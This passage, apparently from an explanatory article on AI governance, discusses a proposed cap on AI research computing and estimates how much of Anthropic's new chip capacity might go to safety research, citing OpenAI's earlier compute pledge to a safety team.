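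The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research. Under such a cap, Anthropic could still use its new TPUs to serve customers but might not be allowed to use many of them for research. The project's Eli Lifland prefers caps to blocking models until their developers show that safety has kept up, an approach that requires difficult judgements about risk. But to enforce a cap, inspectors would need a reliable way to tell research from ordinary use, which may be hard when the same Claude model does both.

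### How much computing goes to safety research?

Anthropic hasn't published what share of its computing goes to safety research. It reports its total research spending, but most of that could be for making Claude more capable. Amodei wrote that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but he gave no number. The transfer of more than 100 employees is better evidence that safety work is growing, but staff numbers are a poor guide to computing, because one large training run can use more chips than hundreds of smaller studies.

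Any figure for the share of computing used for safety would depend on what Anthropic counted as safety work, because training Claude to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and press reports said the team had never received that much.

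If Anthropic gave 5% of the 3.5 gigawatts to safety research, that would be equivalent to about 340,000 H100s, or nearly 30% of the company's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Safety researchers could therefore have far more computing power than ever before while most of the new chips went to making Claude more capable. The outside evaluators at Anthropic could check how much went to safety research if the company agreed with them on what counts as such research and let them publish the result.
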